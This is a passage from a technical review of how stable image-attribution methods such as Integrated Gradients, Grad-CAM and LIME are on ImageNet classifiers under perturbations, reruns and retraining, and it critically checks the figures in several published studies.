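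They explain this by counting paths. The gradient is a sum over all the paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every unit along it is active. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each of two inputs activates half the units in a layer and that a quarter of the units are active for both. At each layer, then, half of the paths still active for one input are also active for the other. After $L$ layers the correlation between the two gradients is

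$$\frac{1}{2^L}$$

which is below 0.1% after ten layers. ResNets do much better, because their skip connections carry each block's input past the block and add it to the output. With batch normalisation, a standard rescaling step, the correlation falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. For a 100-layer ResNet, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network multiplies each block's contribution by 0.1 before adding it.

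It isn't clear how much of this applies to trained ImageNet classifiers. The analysis is for random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* nevertheless cites their result to support the claim that training builds irregular gradients into networks. The assumption about shared units also fits two unrelated photographs better than a photograph and its near-copy, which should share most of their active units. The experiment used closely spaced inputs, so it is better evidence about small changes than the formula is.

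Training on photographs also leaves much of the gradient undetermined. Suppose two pixels, $a$ and $b$, are equally bright in every training image. The classifiers $2a - 3b$ and $-3a + 2b$ then give the same score to every training image, since both reduce to $-a$, but their gradients have opposite signs at each pixel. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a more general result: if the data lie on a surface within the space of all possible images, a function with given values on that surface can have any derivatives perpendicular to it. The paper uses this theorem to argue that someone could deliberately train a classifier to produce misleading maps. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces erratic gradients in those directions, only that matching scores on the data don't rule them out.

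### Experiments on ImageNet

Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) tested 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs on SqueezeNet, a small image classifier. They computed maps with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels. They changed each input value by at most 8, about 3% of the usual 0 to 255 range. The predicted class never changed, and the classifier's confidence didn't change significantly.

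Some of the alterations randomly moved every value up or down by the full amount. For all three explainers, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. That is far more than the roughly 2% that two unrelated maps would share, but still low. On the top-$k$ measure described earlier, which divides by the union of the two sets, a 30% overlap is about 0.18.

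Other alterations were designed to disturb the map, either by making the top pixels less important or by moving the map's centre of mass. These reduced the top-1,000 overlap and the rank correlation far more than random changes did. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three explainers to disturb. In one example, an alteration moved the focus of all three maps from a trailer truck to the cloud above it, but the network still classified the photograph correctly.

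The low overlap under random changes can overstate how different the maps look. Ghorbani and colleagues observed that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and affected mainly small local areas. The shift in the centre of mass was a better guide than overlap to whether a person would see a difference. But all their maps used absolute values, so a reversal like the one in the $|a - b|$ example would count as no change, and the experiment can't show how many signs flipped.

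Dombrowski and colleagues searched for small alterations to photographs that would make their attribution maps resemble chosen targets. They tested six attribution methods, including the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, on VGG-16 with 100 ImageNet photographs per method. The target for each photograph was the attribution map of another photograph, chosen at random, and the altered photographs' maps closely resembled their targets. In a separate demonstration, the target was an image of a sentence stating that the explanation had been manipulated.

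Every photograph kept its predicted class. The class probabilities barely moved, with a median change of about 0.001 across the whole list, so the unchanged top class does not conceal a large drop in confidence. Results were comparable on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, so the problem is probably not specific to VGG-16.

Sarpong and Commey overstate the results of these two papers. They include Grad-CAM among the explainers attacked, but neither paper tested it. They also write that the change in the map can be arbitrarily large. This can't be literally true for the gradient of a given ReLU network, because the network has finitely many linear pieces and therefore finitely many possible gradients.

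### Whether the explainer is at fault

The gradient is supposed to measure how the score responds to tiny changes at one particular image, and that response may change when the image does. Ghorbani and colleagues write that the gradient map "correctly captures the infinitesimal sensitivity at the two inputs". On this view the classifier is fragile, and they warn against concluding that the explanation methods are broken.

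*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) compares gradient maps of ResNet-50 ImageNet classifiers trained in different ways. The ordinary classifier has a noisy map, while classifiers trained to resist adversarial images have sparse ones. The explainer is the same in each case, so the noise must come from the classifier. Adversarial training isn't a complete remedy, since *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) finds that it improves stability under Gaussian noise but can reduce stability on an output-based measure.

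This defence of the gradient is correct, but it doesn't show which part of the photograph mattered. If the map highlights the cloud, the truck score is sensitive to tiny changes in the cloud's pixels, but the network doesn't necessarily use clouds to recognise trucks.

### Tests on newer networks

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, repeated the basic finding in a harder setting, without access to the classifier's weights. They altered ImageNet photographs using only the classifier's predictions and attribution maps. They tested ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16, a transformer, with the gradient, Integrated Gradients and a SHAP variant of DeepLIFT. Their alterations changed the maps considerably more than Gaussian noise of the same nominal strength, and the effect was larger on the transformer. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the altered photographs differed slightly more from the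 originals than the noisy ones did. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports similar manipulation of maps for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so the problem extends beyond ordinary classifiers.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients* has the most useful numbers for current ImageNet classifiers. It compares random alterations with alterations chosen to change the map while keeping the predicted class, and limits both to 0.1 per input value. For Integrated Gradients, it reports the relative change, a version of relative input stability that uses the norms of the whole map and the whole image instead of comparing individual entries, so attributions near zero don't dominate it.

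| Network | Activation function | Max-sensitivity, random | Max-sensitivity, chosen | Relative change, random | Relative change, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | ReLU | 0.69 | 2.04 | 30 | 117 |
| MobileNetV4 | ReLU and smooth | 0.90 | 1.76 | 23 | 41 |
| DeiT3 | Smooth | 0.64 | 1.39 | 42 | 78 |
| ViT-Base | Smooth | 0.47 | 1.29 | 21 | 52 |
| EfficientNet | Smooth | 0.35 | 1.27 | 19 | 65 |
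| EVA-02 | Smooth | 0.66 | 1.17 | 134 | 66 |

Deliberately chosen changes raised max-sensitivity by a factor of 1.8 to 3.7. The calculation with equal weights gave a factor of 388, but it holds only for very small changes. Random changes of up to 0.1 may already alter the maps so much that a deliberate search can't make them much worse. If input values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 is about 25 of 255 brightness steps, three times the limit Ghorbani and colleagues used, and might be visible.

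The figures for chosen alterations are medians over the photographs, and they probably understate the worst case. On EVA-02, the relative change was 134 under random alterations and 66 under chosen ones, but a true worst case must be at least as large as a random one. The search optimized for a change in the map's direction, which is not exactly what either measure captures.

The paper's own explainer had a max-sensitivity below 0.001 on all six networks, even under chosen alterations. Much of its advantage over Integrated Gradients may come from the scale of its maps. On relative change, which ignores scale, it scored between 1 and 14. This was still better than Integrated Gradients on every network, but on MobileNetV4 the difference was a factor of about 4 rather than thousands.

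Four of the six networks use only smooth activation functions, so their gradients never jump, but Integrated Gradients was unstable on those too. The instability therefore doesn't require the sharp corners of ReLU, though they make it easy to illustrate. The gradient of a smooth function can still change a lot over a short distance. GELU, the activation function in ViT-Base and DeiT3, bends at zero about as sharply as softplus with $\beta = 3$, and a deep network applies it many times.

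## How far ordinary image changes move ImageNet attributions

Photographs change in ordinary ways, such as when someone tilts the camera, a sensor adds noise in dim light, or a website compresses the file, without an attacker searching for the worst alterations. FASS, the benchmark from Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, tests how much changes like these affect attribution maps. Several of its published numbers contradict each other, so only some of its results are usable.

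### Four explainers and five image changes

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar used 40,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks pretrained on ImageNet. ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer. They altered each photograph in five ways:

- a rotation of 15 degrees
- a sideways shift of 20 pixels
- a 50% increase in brightness
- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1
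- JPEG compression at quality 40

Black fills the parts of the frame that a rotation or shift leaves empty. Each change has only one strength, so the results don't show whether a 5-degree tilt would do much less damage than a 15-degree one. When a network kept its top class on the altered photograph, the two researchers compared the maps from before and after. These are the average ImageNet scores:

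| Explainer | SSIM | Rank score | Spearman correlation | Top-100 overlap | Shared entries in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 11 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.93 | 0.314 | 48 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.16 | 0.072 | 13 |

The Spearman column lists correlations converted back from the rescaled values described earlier, where 0.5 means no relation. The last column gives the overlap as a count, which is approximate because the overlap is an average.

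The correlations are 0.21 for Integrated Gradients and 0.16 for LIME. These are too low to support Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's claims that Integrated Gradients largely preserves the order of importance and that LIME's ranking is comparatively well preserved. They discuss the rescaled scores as if they were ordinary correlations. Integrated Gradients also keeps only about 11 of its 100 highest entries, although two unrelated maps would share fewer than one.

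A few extreme attributions can inflate SSIM even for unrelated maps, which may be why the SSIM of 0.706 looks much better than this. The effect probably raises LIME's SSIM less, because its map consists of about 100 flat patches with jumps between them.

LIME has the lowest average score of the four explainers only because of SSIM. It beats GradientSHAP on rank, and both GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients on top-100 overlap. However, the overlap is hard to interpret for LIME because every entry in a patch gets the same attribution. A typical patch covers about 500 pixels, or 1,500 entries across the colour channels, so the overlap depends partly on how the software breaks ties when it picks the top 100.

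The similar results for Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP aren't independent evidence. FASS gives GradientSHAP a single all-zero baseline rather than a range of baselines to average over, so GradientSHAP estimates the same integral as Integrated Gradients, using a few random points. The two should therefore agree apart from sampling error.

### Why Grad-CAM looks steadier

For the three convolutional networks, Grad-CAM produces a 7 by 7 grid. Each of its 49 values covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels, and interpolation fills in the rest of the 224 by 224 map. FASS then compares 150,528 entries that all come from 49 numbers. (ViT-B/16 divides the photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so its grid would be 14 by 14.)

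A coarse map will nearly always look steadier than a fine one. Suppose each pixel's attribution has a steady part, which is the same throughout a block and in both maps, and a random part, which differs from pixel to pixel and from map to map. If the random part has four times the variance of the steady part, the correlation between the two maps is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 4} = 0.2$$

which is about what Integrated Gradients scored. Now average each map over its 32 by 32 blocks. This divides the variance of the random part by 1,024, so the correlation becomes

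$$\frac{1}{1 + 4/1024} \approx 0.996$$

Only the resolution of the explainer's map has changed. Real attributions aren't this tidy, and the gain would be smaller if neighbouring pixels changed together. Grad-CAM also takes its values from a late layer rather than averaging pixel attributions, and each cell in that layer already combines information from a large part of the photograph. But the effect is similar, and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the coarse grid filters out local changes.

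A coarse grid also reduces how much movement changes the attributions, for rotations as well as for the 20-pixel shift. In a 15-degree rotation, a pixel at distance $r$ from the centre moves by about $0.26r$, so nearly 90% of the pixels move by less than 32 pixels, the width of one cell.

Grad-CAM's weaker result on top-100 overlap fits this explanation. After interpolation, the top 100 entries cluster around the peak of the map. If the peak moves to a neighbouring cell, the overlap can fall to zero while the ranks across the rest of the map barely change.

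A fairer test would average the Integrated Gradients maps over Grad-CAM's grid before scoring them, but FASS doesn't do this. Grad-CAM's stability is still useful for finding roughly where the evidence lies, though Grad-CAM doesn't show which pixels mattered.

### Image changes that almost no prediction survived

The supplement by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar lists retention for each network on ImageNet:

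| Network | Rotation | Noise | Shift, brightness and JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 58.8% | 70.1% | Below 0.1% each |
| DenseNet-121 | 58.4% | 70.5% | Below 0.1% each |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 68.3% | 71.3% | Below 0.1% each |
| ViT-B/16 | 35.7% | 73.0% | Below 0.1% each |

Retention below 0.1% means fewer than 40 of the 40,000 photographs kept their predicted class. The scores for shift, brightness and JPEG therefore describe a tiny and probably unusual set of photographs. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar flag these scores and advise caution, but still include them in each network's average, where they make up three fifths of the total.

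The retention figures are hard to believe. With 1,000 classes, two unrelated predictions would agree about 0.1% of the time if every class were equally likely. Taken at face value, the figures mean that a network's prediction for a compressed photograph is unrelated to its prediction for the original. ImageNet photographs are already JPEG files, and networks commonly train on randomly cropped photographs, so neither compression nor a small shift should change predictions this much.

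Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the black border causes the failures under shifting. But a 15-degree rotation blackens about as much of the frame (10%) as a 20-pixel shift (9%), and ResNet-50 kept its prediction on 58.8% of the rotated photographs. They also blame overexposed pixels for the brightness result and block patterns for the JPEG result. These could change some predictions, but they could not change almost all predictions on four different networks.

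An error in the code seems more likely. Retention would be about this low if, for example, the software compared each altered photograph with the wrong original. This is only a guess, but the code is public, so someone could check it.

Other retention figures in the paper don't fit together:

- Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar write that every condition in the study has at least 553 retained pairs. On ImageNet that would be 1.4% of the photographs, not less than 0.1%.
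- They give 63.3% as ImageNet's average retention across all the image changes. The supplement's figures produce that number only if we leave out shift, brightness and JPEG. With all five changes, the average is about 25%.
- Their average retention under rotation across three datasets is 30.9%. The supplement's figures average 49.3%, and they come to 30.9% only if all four ImageNet networks count as zero.

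The abstract's claim that up to 99% of pairs involve a changed prediction depends on the suspicious conditions. There is still a good case for filtering out pairs with changed predictions, since rotation changed 45% of predictions on average and noise changed 29%.

### What the rotation and noise scores show

Only rotation and noise leave enough ImageNet photographs for a useful score. The supplement gives just the average of the three measures for these, not the separate SSIM, rank and overlap scores. The ranges below run from the lowest network to the highest:

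| Explainer | Rotation | Noise | Average in the main paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.466–0.497 | 0.613–0.768 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.465–0.490 | 0.568–0.626 | 0.429 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.726–0.779 | 0.822–0.915 | 0.722 |
| LIME | 0.370–0.410 | 0.470–0.570 | 0.332 |

For every explainer, the average in the main paper is lower than every rotation and noise score. This would be impossible if each retained pair had equal weight, because almost all the pairs come from rotation and noise. Giving each condition equal weight doesn't explain the averages either. For Grad-CAM, that produces 0.790 for ResNet-50 and 0.829 for ConvNeXt-Tiny, which Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar quote as the lowest and highest of the four networks. The average across networks would then be at least 0.790, but the main paper reports 0.722.

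The paper also seems to have swapped ViT-B/16's Integrated Gradients scores for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. It reports 0.534 on ImageNet and 0.571 on CIFAR-10, but the supplement's figures average to 0.571 on ImageNet and 0.534 on CIFAR-10.

The separate SSIM, rank and overlap scores come from the same table as the doubtful averages, so they are best treated as rough. The order of the explainers is more reliable. Grad-CAM scored highest and LIME lowest on each network, under both rotation and noise. Integrated Gradients beat GradientSHAP under noise, and the two were nearly tied under rotation.

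#### Rotation

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that rotating or shifting a photograph destabilises attributions more than changing its brightness or adding noise, and that testing with noise alone overstates how robust explainers are. They acknowledge that this is effectively a comparison of rotation with noise, because few predictions stayed the same under the other changes.

A bigger problem is that they apparently don't rotate the maps back before comparing them. A 15-degree rotation moves the average pixel about 22 pixels, and only about 46 of the 50,176 pixels move less than one pixel. Without realignment, a difference between the maps could mean either that the explainer is unstable or that the map correctly followed the object.

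Integrated Gradients maps seem to agree very little under rotation. They scored between 0.466 and 0.497, barely above the 0.44 expected for two unrelated maps. That baseline is the average of a rank score of 0.5, an overlap near 0, and the SSIM of 0.82 from the earlier example.

Rotation is also less consistently harmful than the paper claims. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients scored higher under rotation than under noise on three of the four networks, though the paper reports the opposite for all four explainers and all three datasets.

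#### Differences between networks

Noise is the fairest comparison in FASS, because it doesn't move anything in the frame and all four networks kept between 70% and 73% of their predictions under it. Integrated Gradients scored 0.768 on ViT-B/16 and no more than 0.642 on the convolutional networks. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that transformers' gradients are more resistant to image changes. But with Grad-CAM, ViT-B/16 had the lowest score of the four, 0.822, and DenseNet-121 had the highest, 0.915.

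This weakens their conclusion that stability depends mainly on the explainer and that users gain more by changing explainers than networks. The conclusion holds for Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, where the two differ by 0.235 under noise. On ViT-B/16 they differ by only 0.054, while switching from ConvNeXt-Tiny to ViT-B/16 improves Integrated Gradients by 0.155.

The position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* reports a similar reversal for chest X-rays. Of two relatives of Grad-CAM, LayerCAM was most stable on InceptionV3 and Grad-CAM++ was most stable on DenseNet201. All the networks tested separated the X-rays almost perfectly, so these differences in stability could not be predicted from their accuracy. The experiment used medical images and only a few networks, but the noise scores on ImageNet are consistent with its result.

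### Integrated Gradients and its relatives under random noise

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* compares its new explainer with five older ones on 100 ImageNet validation photographs. It makes 50 randomly altered copies of each photograph and bases the score on the copy that changes the attribution map most.

Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad are familiar from earlier. The other three change the path from baseline to photograph or the way the gradients add up along it:

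- Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it.
- Guided Integrated Gradients chooses its path as it goes, moving the inputs with small gradients first.
- IDGI keeps the ordinary path but divides each change in the score among the inputs in proportion to their squared gradients.

The table sets their relative change beside the figures for Integrated Gradients given earlier. Lower is more stable.

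| Network | Integrated Gradients | Guided | Blur | IDGI | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 30.3 | 88.4 | 12.5 | 18.7 | 102.3 |
| EfficientNet | 18.8 | 23.0 | 6.3 | 12.7 | 17.0 |
| MobileNetV4 | 23.1 | 30.2 | 9.9 | 16.0 | 24.1 |
| ViT-Base | 20.6 | 20.3 | 7.1 | 15.9 | 12.5 |
| EVA-02 | 134.2 | 21.6 | 11.7 | 13.4 | 16.8 |
| DeiT3 | 42.1 | 49.9 | 9.6 | 13.1 | 40.3 |

These changes are large. Two unrelated maps of equal length would score roughly 12 to 24, depending on how the software scales pixel values. Integrated Gradients scores in or above that range on every network, so in the worst of 50 noisy copies, its map is typically about as far from the original as an unrelated map would be.

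Maps of equal length cannot produce scores around 100, however different their patterns. The altered map must be much longer than the original, and a few photographs with very faint original maps could produce such scores. This may explain why Integrated Gradients scored 134.2 on EVA-02 even though its max-sensitivity there was unremarkable.

Blur Integrated Gradients was the most stable of the five methods on all six networks, probably because blurring averages out random noise, so most of the images on the method's path hardly change when noise is added to the photograph. If so, the advantage might not carry over to a change that survives blurring, such as a shift in brightness. On Oxford-IIIT Pet, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, Blur Integrated Gradients was the most stable method on four of five networks.

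Guided Integrated Gradients was designed to reduce noise in the maps, but it was less stable than ordinary Integrated Gradients on four of the six networks. It selects inputs whose gradients fall below a cut-off, so a slight change to the image can move a gradient across the cut-off and change the integration path.

SmoothGrad was 5 to 17 times as stable as Integrated Gradients on max-sensitivity, depending on the network, but on relative change it was slightly worse on MobileNetV4 and more than three times worse on ResNet101. Much of its advantage on max-sensitivity must therefore come from the smaller scale of its maps. The same is true of IDGI, whose lead over Integrated Gradients on ResNet101 falls from a factor of about 69 on max-sensitivity to 1.6 on relative change.

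Integrated Gradients is the only explainer that appears in both studies, and both find that noise changes its maps substantially. In both, it is more stable on a ViT-Base transformer than on a ResNet. But results from the wider set of networks in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients* don't support a general advantage for transformers. Integrated Gradients was less stable on the transformers DeiT3 and EVA-02 than on ResNet101. It was most stable on EfficientNet, a convolutional network.

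The scores also aren't directly comparable because FASS makes one noisy copy of each photograph and averages over the photographs, while the other study takes the worst of 50 copies. FASS discards cases where the prediction changes. The other study describes no such check for its random alterations, so some of the instability it reports may be a correct response to a changed prediction.

GradientSHAP, LIME and SmoothGrad use random sampling. If the software draws new samples for the altered photograph, the map will change even when the alteration has no effect. Neither study reports how much these explainers' maps differ between two runs on the same photograph, so we can't tell how much of their instability comes from altering the image.

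## How much attributions change between runs

Computing the map of an unaltered photograph more than once shows how much instability has nothing to do with the image. There are three ways to run the computation again:

- with the same explainer and settings but a new random seed, the number that determines a program's random draws
- with the same explainer but a different setting, such as a larger number of samples
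- with the same explainer and settings but a retrained classifier

If two runs differ only in their random seed, any disagreement between their attribution maps is sampling error. Changing a setting may change what the explainer calculates. Retraining changes the network itself, so each map may be correct for its own network.

Of the explainers covered here, only SmoothGrad, GradientSHAP and LIME sample at random, so only their attributions change with the seed. The gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM are deterministic, although Integrated Gradients depends on its baseline and number of steps.

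### New random draws

SmoothGrad and GradientSHAP average over random samples, so two runs agree better when each uses more samples. Suppose the random part of a single sample's attributions has 20 times the variance of the steady part, which is the same in every run. With $n$ samples per run, the correlation between two runs is about

$$\frac{1}{1 + 20/n}$$

If the noise variance of a single sample is 20 times the variance of the exact attributions across pixels, two runs with n samples each should have a correlation of about n/(n + 20). This is 0.2 with 5 samples (Captum's default for GradientSHAP), 0.71 with 50, and 0.98 with 800. The ratio of 20 is only an illustration, but anyone can check their own case by running the explainer twice on the same image and comparing the maps. If the maps disagree, more samples will help, though computing time grows in proportion to the number of samples.

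In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) measured how much LIME's explanations of ImageNet photographs change between runs. They computed 10 explanations for each of 100 photographs, using the classifier InceptionV3. They kept the superpixels fixed and changed only which ones LIME hid in each sample. They also tested two variants, LIME-G and their own method, LILI, which fill the hidden superpixels with plausible content from an image-generating network instead of LIME's flat colour.

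For each photograph, they took the ten patches with the largest average weight, ignoring the sign, and measured how well the runs agreed on their order. The measure is Kendall's W:

$$W = \frac{12\sum_j (R_j - \bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

Here $R_j$ is the sum of the ranks that patch $j$ received over $m$ runs, $\bar{R}$ is the average of these sums, and $n$ is the number of patches. $W$ is 1 when every run ranks the patches in the same order, and it is 0.1 on average for ten unrelated orders. The average Spearman correlation over all pairs of runs is $(mW - 1)/(m - 1)$.

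| Explainer | Mean W | Standard deviation across photographs | Average correlation between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.889 | 0.080 | 0.88 |
| LILI | 0.852 | 0.109 | 0.84 |
| LIME-G | 0.723 | 0.184 | 0.69 |

These scores somewhat overstate stability. A patch that ranked high in only one run would probably not make the top ten on average, so the comparison leaves out some of the least stable patches. The patches with the largest weights are also the easiest to rank consistently.

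Still, 0.88 is far above LIME's correlation of 0.16 in FASS when the photograph changed. New random draws are therefore probably not the main reason for LIME's poor result there, although FASS compared whole maps and used other networks.

Lindl and colleagues suggest why generated content makes the explanations less stable. LIME always replaces a given patch with the same colour, but the generated content depends on the other hidden patches, so hiding one patch can have a different effect each time. They also enlarged the hidden areas by 5 pixels for LILI and LIME-G, so neighbouring patches overlap.

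LIME was the most stable of the three methods, but it did not score best on the paper's measure of explanation quality. This measure crops the photograph to the highlighted region and takes the logarithm of the crop's relative area minus the logarithm of the class probability for the crop. Lower scores are better, so a small crop that the classifier still recognises scores well. LILI averaged −1.73 with the 5-pixel enlargement, LIME-G −1.65 and LIME −1.63. These differences are small compared with the variation between photographs, so they don't prove that LILI is better.

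### Different settings

In 2020, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, in *SAM*, tested how much an explainer's attributions depend on its settings. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and two classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, each in an ordinary version and a robust version trained to ignore small adversarial changes to the image. The robust training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76% to 56%.

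The Sliding Patch explainer covers part of the photograph with a square, moves the square from one position to another, and records how the class probability changes. The Meaningful Perturbation explainer searches for the smallest area that, when blurred, brings the class probability close to zero. It refines this area over many steps, so the result depends on when the search stops.

| Explainer | Setting | Reference value | Other values | Are maps more consistent on robust classifiers? |
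|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Noisy copies | 50 | 100 to 800 | Yes |
| Meaningful Perturbation | Blur radius | 10 | 5, 30 | Yes |
| Meaningful Perturbation | Search steps | 300 | 10, 150, 450 | Yes |
| Meaningful Perturbation | Random seed | – | – | Yes |
| Sliding Patch | Patch width in pixels | 29 | 5, 17, 41, 53 | Not significantly |
| LIME | Random seed, number of samples | – | – | Not on every measure |

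Some of these settings only control how accurately the explainer calculates its result. SmoothGrad estimates the same average gradient with 50 copies as with 800, but the 800-copy map should be closer to it. In one example, the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two maps was more than five times as large for ResNet-50 as for its robust version.

Other settings, most clearly patch width, change what the explainer calculates. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball 19 pixels wide on a black image and found that the highlighted square grew with the patch, because a wider patch overlaps the ball at more positions. A 5-pixel patch overlaps it at 23 horizontal positions (19 + 5 − 1), and a 53-pixel patch at 71. With a ball 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels produced a blank map because they hid too little of the ball to affect the classifier much.

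Each of these maps correctly shows the effect of covering part of the image with a patch of that width, but the highlighted area doesn't measure the size of the evidence. On the photographs, changing the patch width altered the maps more than changing SmoothGrad's number of copies or Meaningful Perturbation's seed.

Increasing the blur radius made Meaningful Perturbation's maps noisier and sparser for the ordinary ResNet-50 but smoother and more concentrated for the robust one. In an extreme example, the SSIM between maps made with different radii was 0.27 for the ordinary network and 0.85 for the robust one. The number of search steps also affects the comparison, because the search converges within about 10 steps on the robust networks but takes longer on the ordinary ones.

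Meaningful Perturbation normally starts its search from a fixed circular mask, which biases it towards a certain kind of map. Starting from a random mask avoids this bias but makes the map depend on the seed. Maps from different seeds were 1.22 times as consistent on robust classifiers as on ordinary ones.

Robust training didn't reliably help LIME. Bansal and colleagues suggest that robust networks resist small changes to individual pixels but not the removal of whole patches. They also describe LIME as highly sensitive to its seed. This is compatible with the W of 0.889, because the order of the ten largest patches can be similar across runs while the rest of the map varies.

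Bansal and colleagues also scored the accuracy of attributions by adding pixels to a blank image, highest attribution first, and measuring how quickly the class probability rose. The average score varied 130.5 times as much when they changed the number of superpixels as when they changed the seed.

The researchers averaged scores over all 1,735 photographs before measuring the variation, which understates how much the seed matters when explaining a single photograph. If a seed's effects on different photographs are independent, averaging shrinks them by a factor of about 42, the square root of 1,735. Changing the number of superpixels could shift most photographs' scores in the same direction, and averaging wouldn't remove that shift. For one photograph, the ratio could therefore be closer to 3 than to 130.

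Maps that look the same can also score differently. Changing the width of a 53-pixel patch by one pixel left the maps almost identical (SSIM close to 1), but the score for locating the object varied by about 10% of its mean.

### Retrained classifiers

To find out how much maps change when the classifier changes, researchers have to train it several times. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, did this for ResNet-50 on 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Their procedure works as follows:

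1. Divide the training images at random into several equal parts, called folds.
2. Train one network for each fold, using all the images except those in that fold, and check that the networks are about equally accurate.
3. Choose a photograph and compute its map with the network that did not train on it.
4. Compute its map with each of the other networks, which did train on it, and compare each with the first map. The distance between two maps is $1 - |\rho|$, where $\rho$ is their Spearman correlation.
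5. If both networks classified the photograph correctly, add the distance to a set $S^{=}$. If only one did, add it to a set $S^{\ne}$. If both were wrong, discard it.
6. Repeat this for the other photographs.

Every comparison includes one network that was not trained on the photograph, because two networks that had both memorised it might produce similar attribution maps for that reason alone.

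The first score is MeGe, short for mean generalizability. It is high when networks that are both right produce similar maps:

$$\text{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{average distance in } S^{=}}$$

An explainer that returned the same map for every network would have a perfect MeGe of 1. The second score, ReCo (relative consistency), guards against this by testing whether the maps differ more when only one of the networks is right. It looks for the distance $\gamma$ that best separates the two sets:

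$$\text{ReCo} = \max_\gamma \big(\text{TPR}(\gamma) + \text{TNR}(\gamma) - 1\big)$$

TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates when $\gamma$ is the threshold between $S^{=}$ and $S^{\ne}$. Perfect separation gives 1. An explainer that always returns the same map gets 0 because all its distances are equal.

The table includes Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, and RISE, which hides random parts of the photograph and averages the masks, weighting each by the resulting class probability. The CIFAR-10 columns are for a ResNet-18.

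| Explainer | MeGe, ImageNet | MeGe, CIFAR-10 | ReCo, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| RISE | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

On ImageNet, RISE had a ReCo of 0.59, while Integrated Gradients had only 0.16. This means the Integrated Gradients maps from two networks differed only slightly more when one network was wrong than when both were right.

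Several of the published MeGe scores are below 0.5, which is impossible with a distance of $1 - |\rho|$ because that distance can't exceed 1. Leaving out the absolute value wouldn't explain this, because a score of 0.33 would then require a correlation of about −1, meaning that retraining almost exactly reversed the maps. The scores apparently come from a different distance or scale, so they can't be converted into correlations, and even the order of the explainers is uncertain.

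Fel and colleagues point out that the scores for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input may also be too high. Both methods multiply by the image, so two maps can agree partly because they were multiplied by the same image.

Fel and colleagues checked that their scores, MeGe and ReCo, depend on the quality of the classifier. They added noise to between 5% and 30% of a network's layers, or trained it with wrong labels for 5% to 30% of the images. Both scores fell as the share of noisy layers or wrong labels rose.

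The results also depend on the kind of network. On CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad scored higher with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can change by no more than the input does, than with a ResNet-18 of similar accuracy. MeGe rose from 0.46 to 0.60, and ReCo rose from 0.15 to 0.90. But Grad-CAM++ scored worse on both measures with the 1-Lipschitz networks.

Classifying 50 ImageNet classes is easier than classifying 1,000, since fewer of the classes look alike. A network that has to separate over a hundred dog breeds may need finer details, and its attributions might vary more or less between training runs than those of the 50-class networks did.

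### Retraining on other data

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) separated two possible causes of disagreement by retraining networks either with a new random seed or with a single training example removed. It used seven datasets, none of which is ImageNet. Two contain images, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and Colorectal Histology (tissue), and the other five are tables of financial or medical data.

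The explainer was the plain gradient. As a baseline, the researchers compared the attributions of different inputs in the same network. The table shows average correlations, with the baseline in brackets:

| Dataset | New seed | One example removed |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.28 (0.02) | 0.60 (0.02) |
| Adult | 0.93 (0.07) | 0.95 (0.14) |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.83 (0.36) | 0.96 (0.37) |
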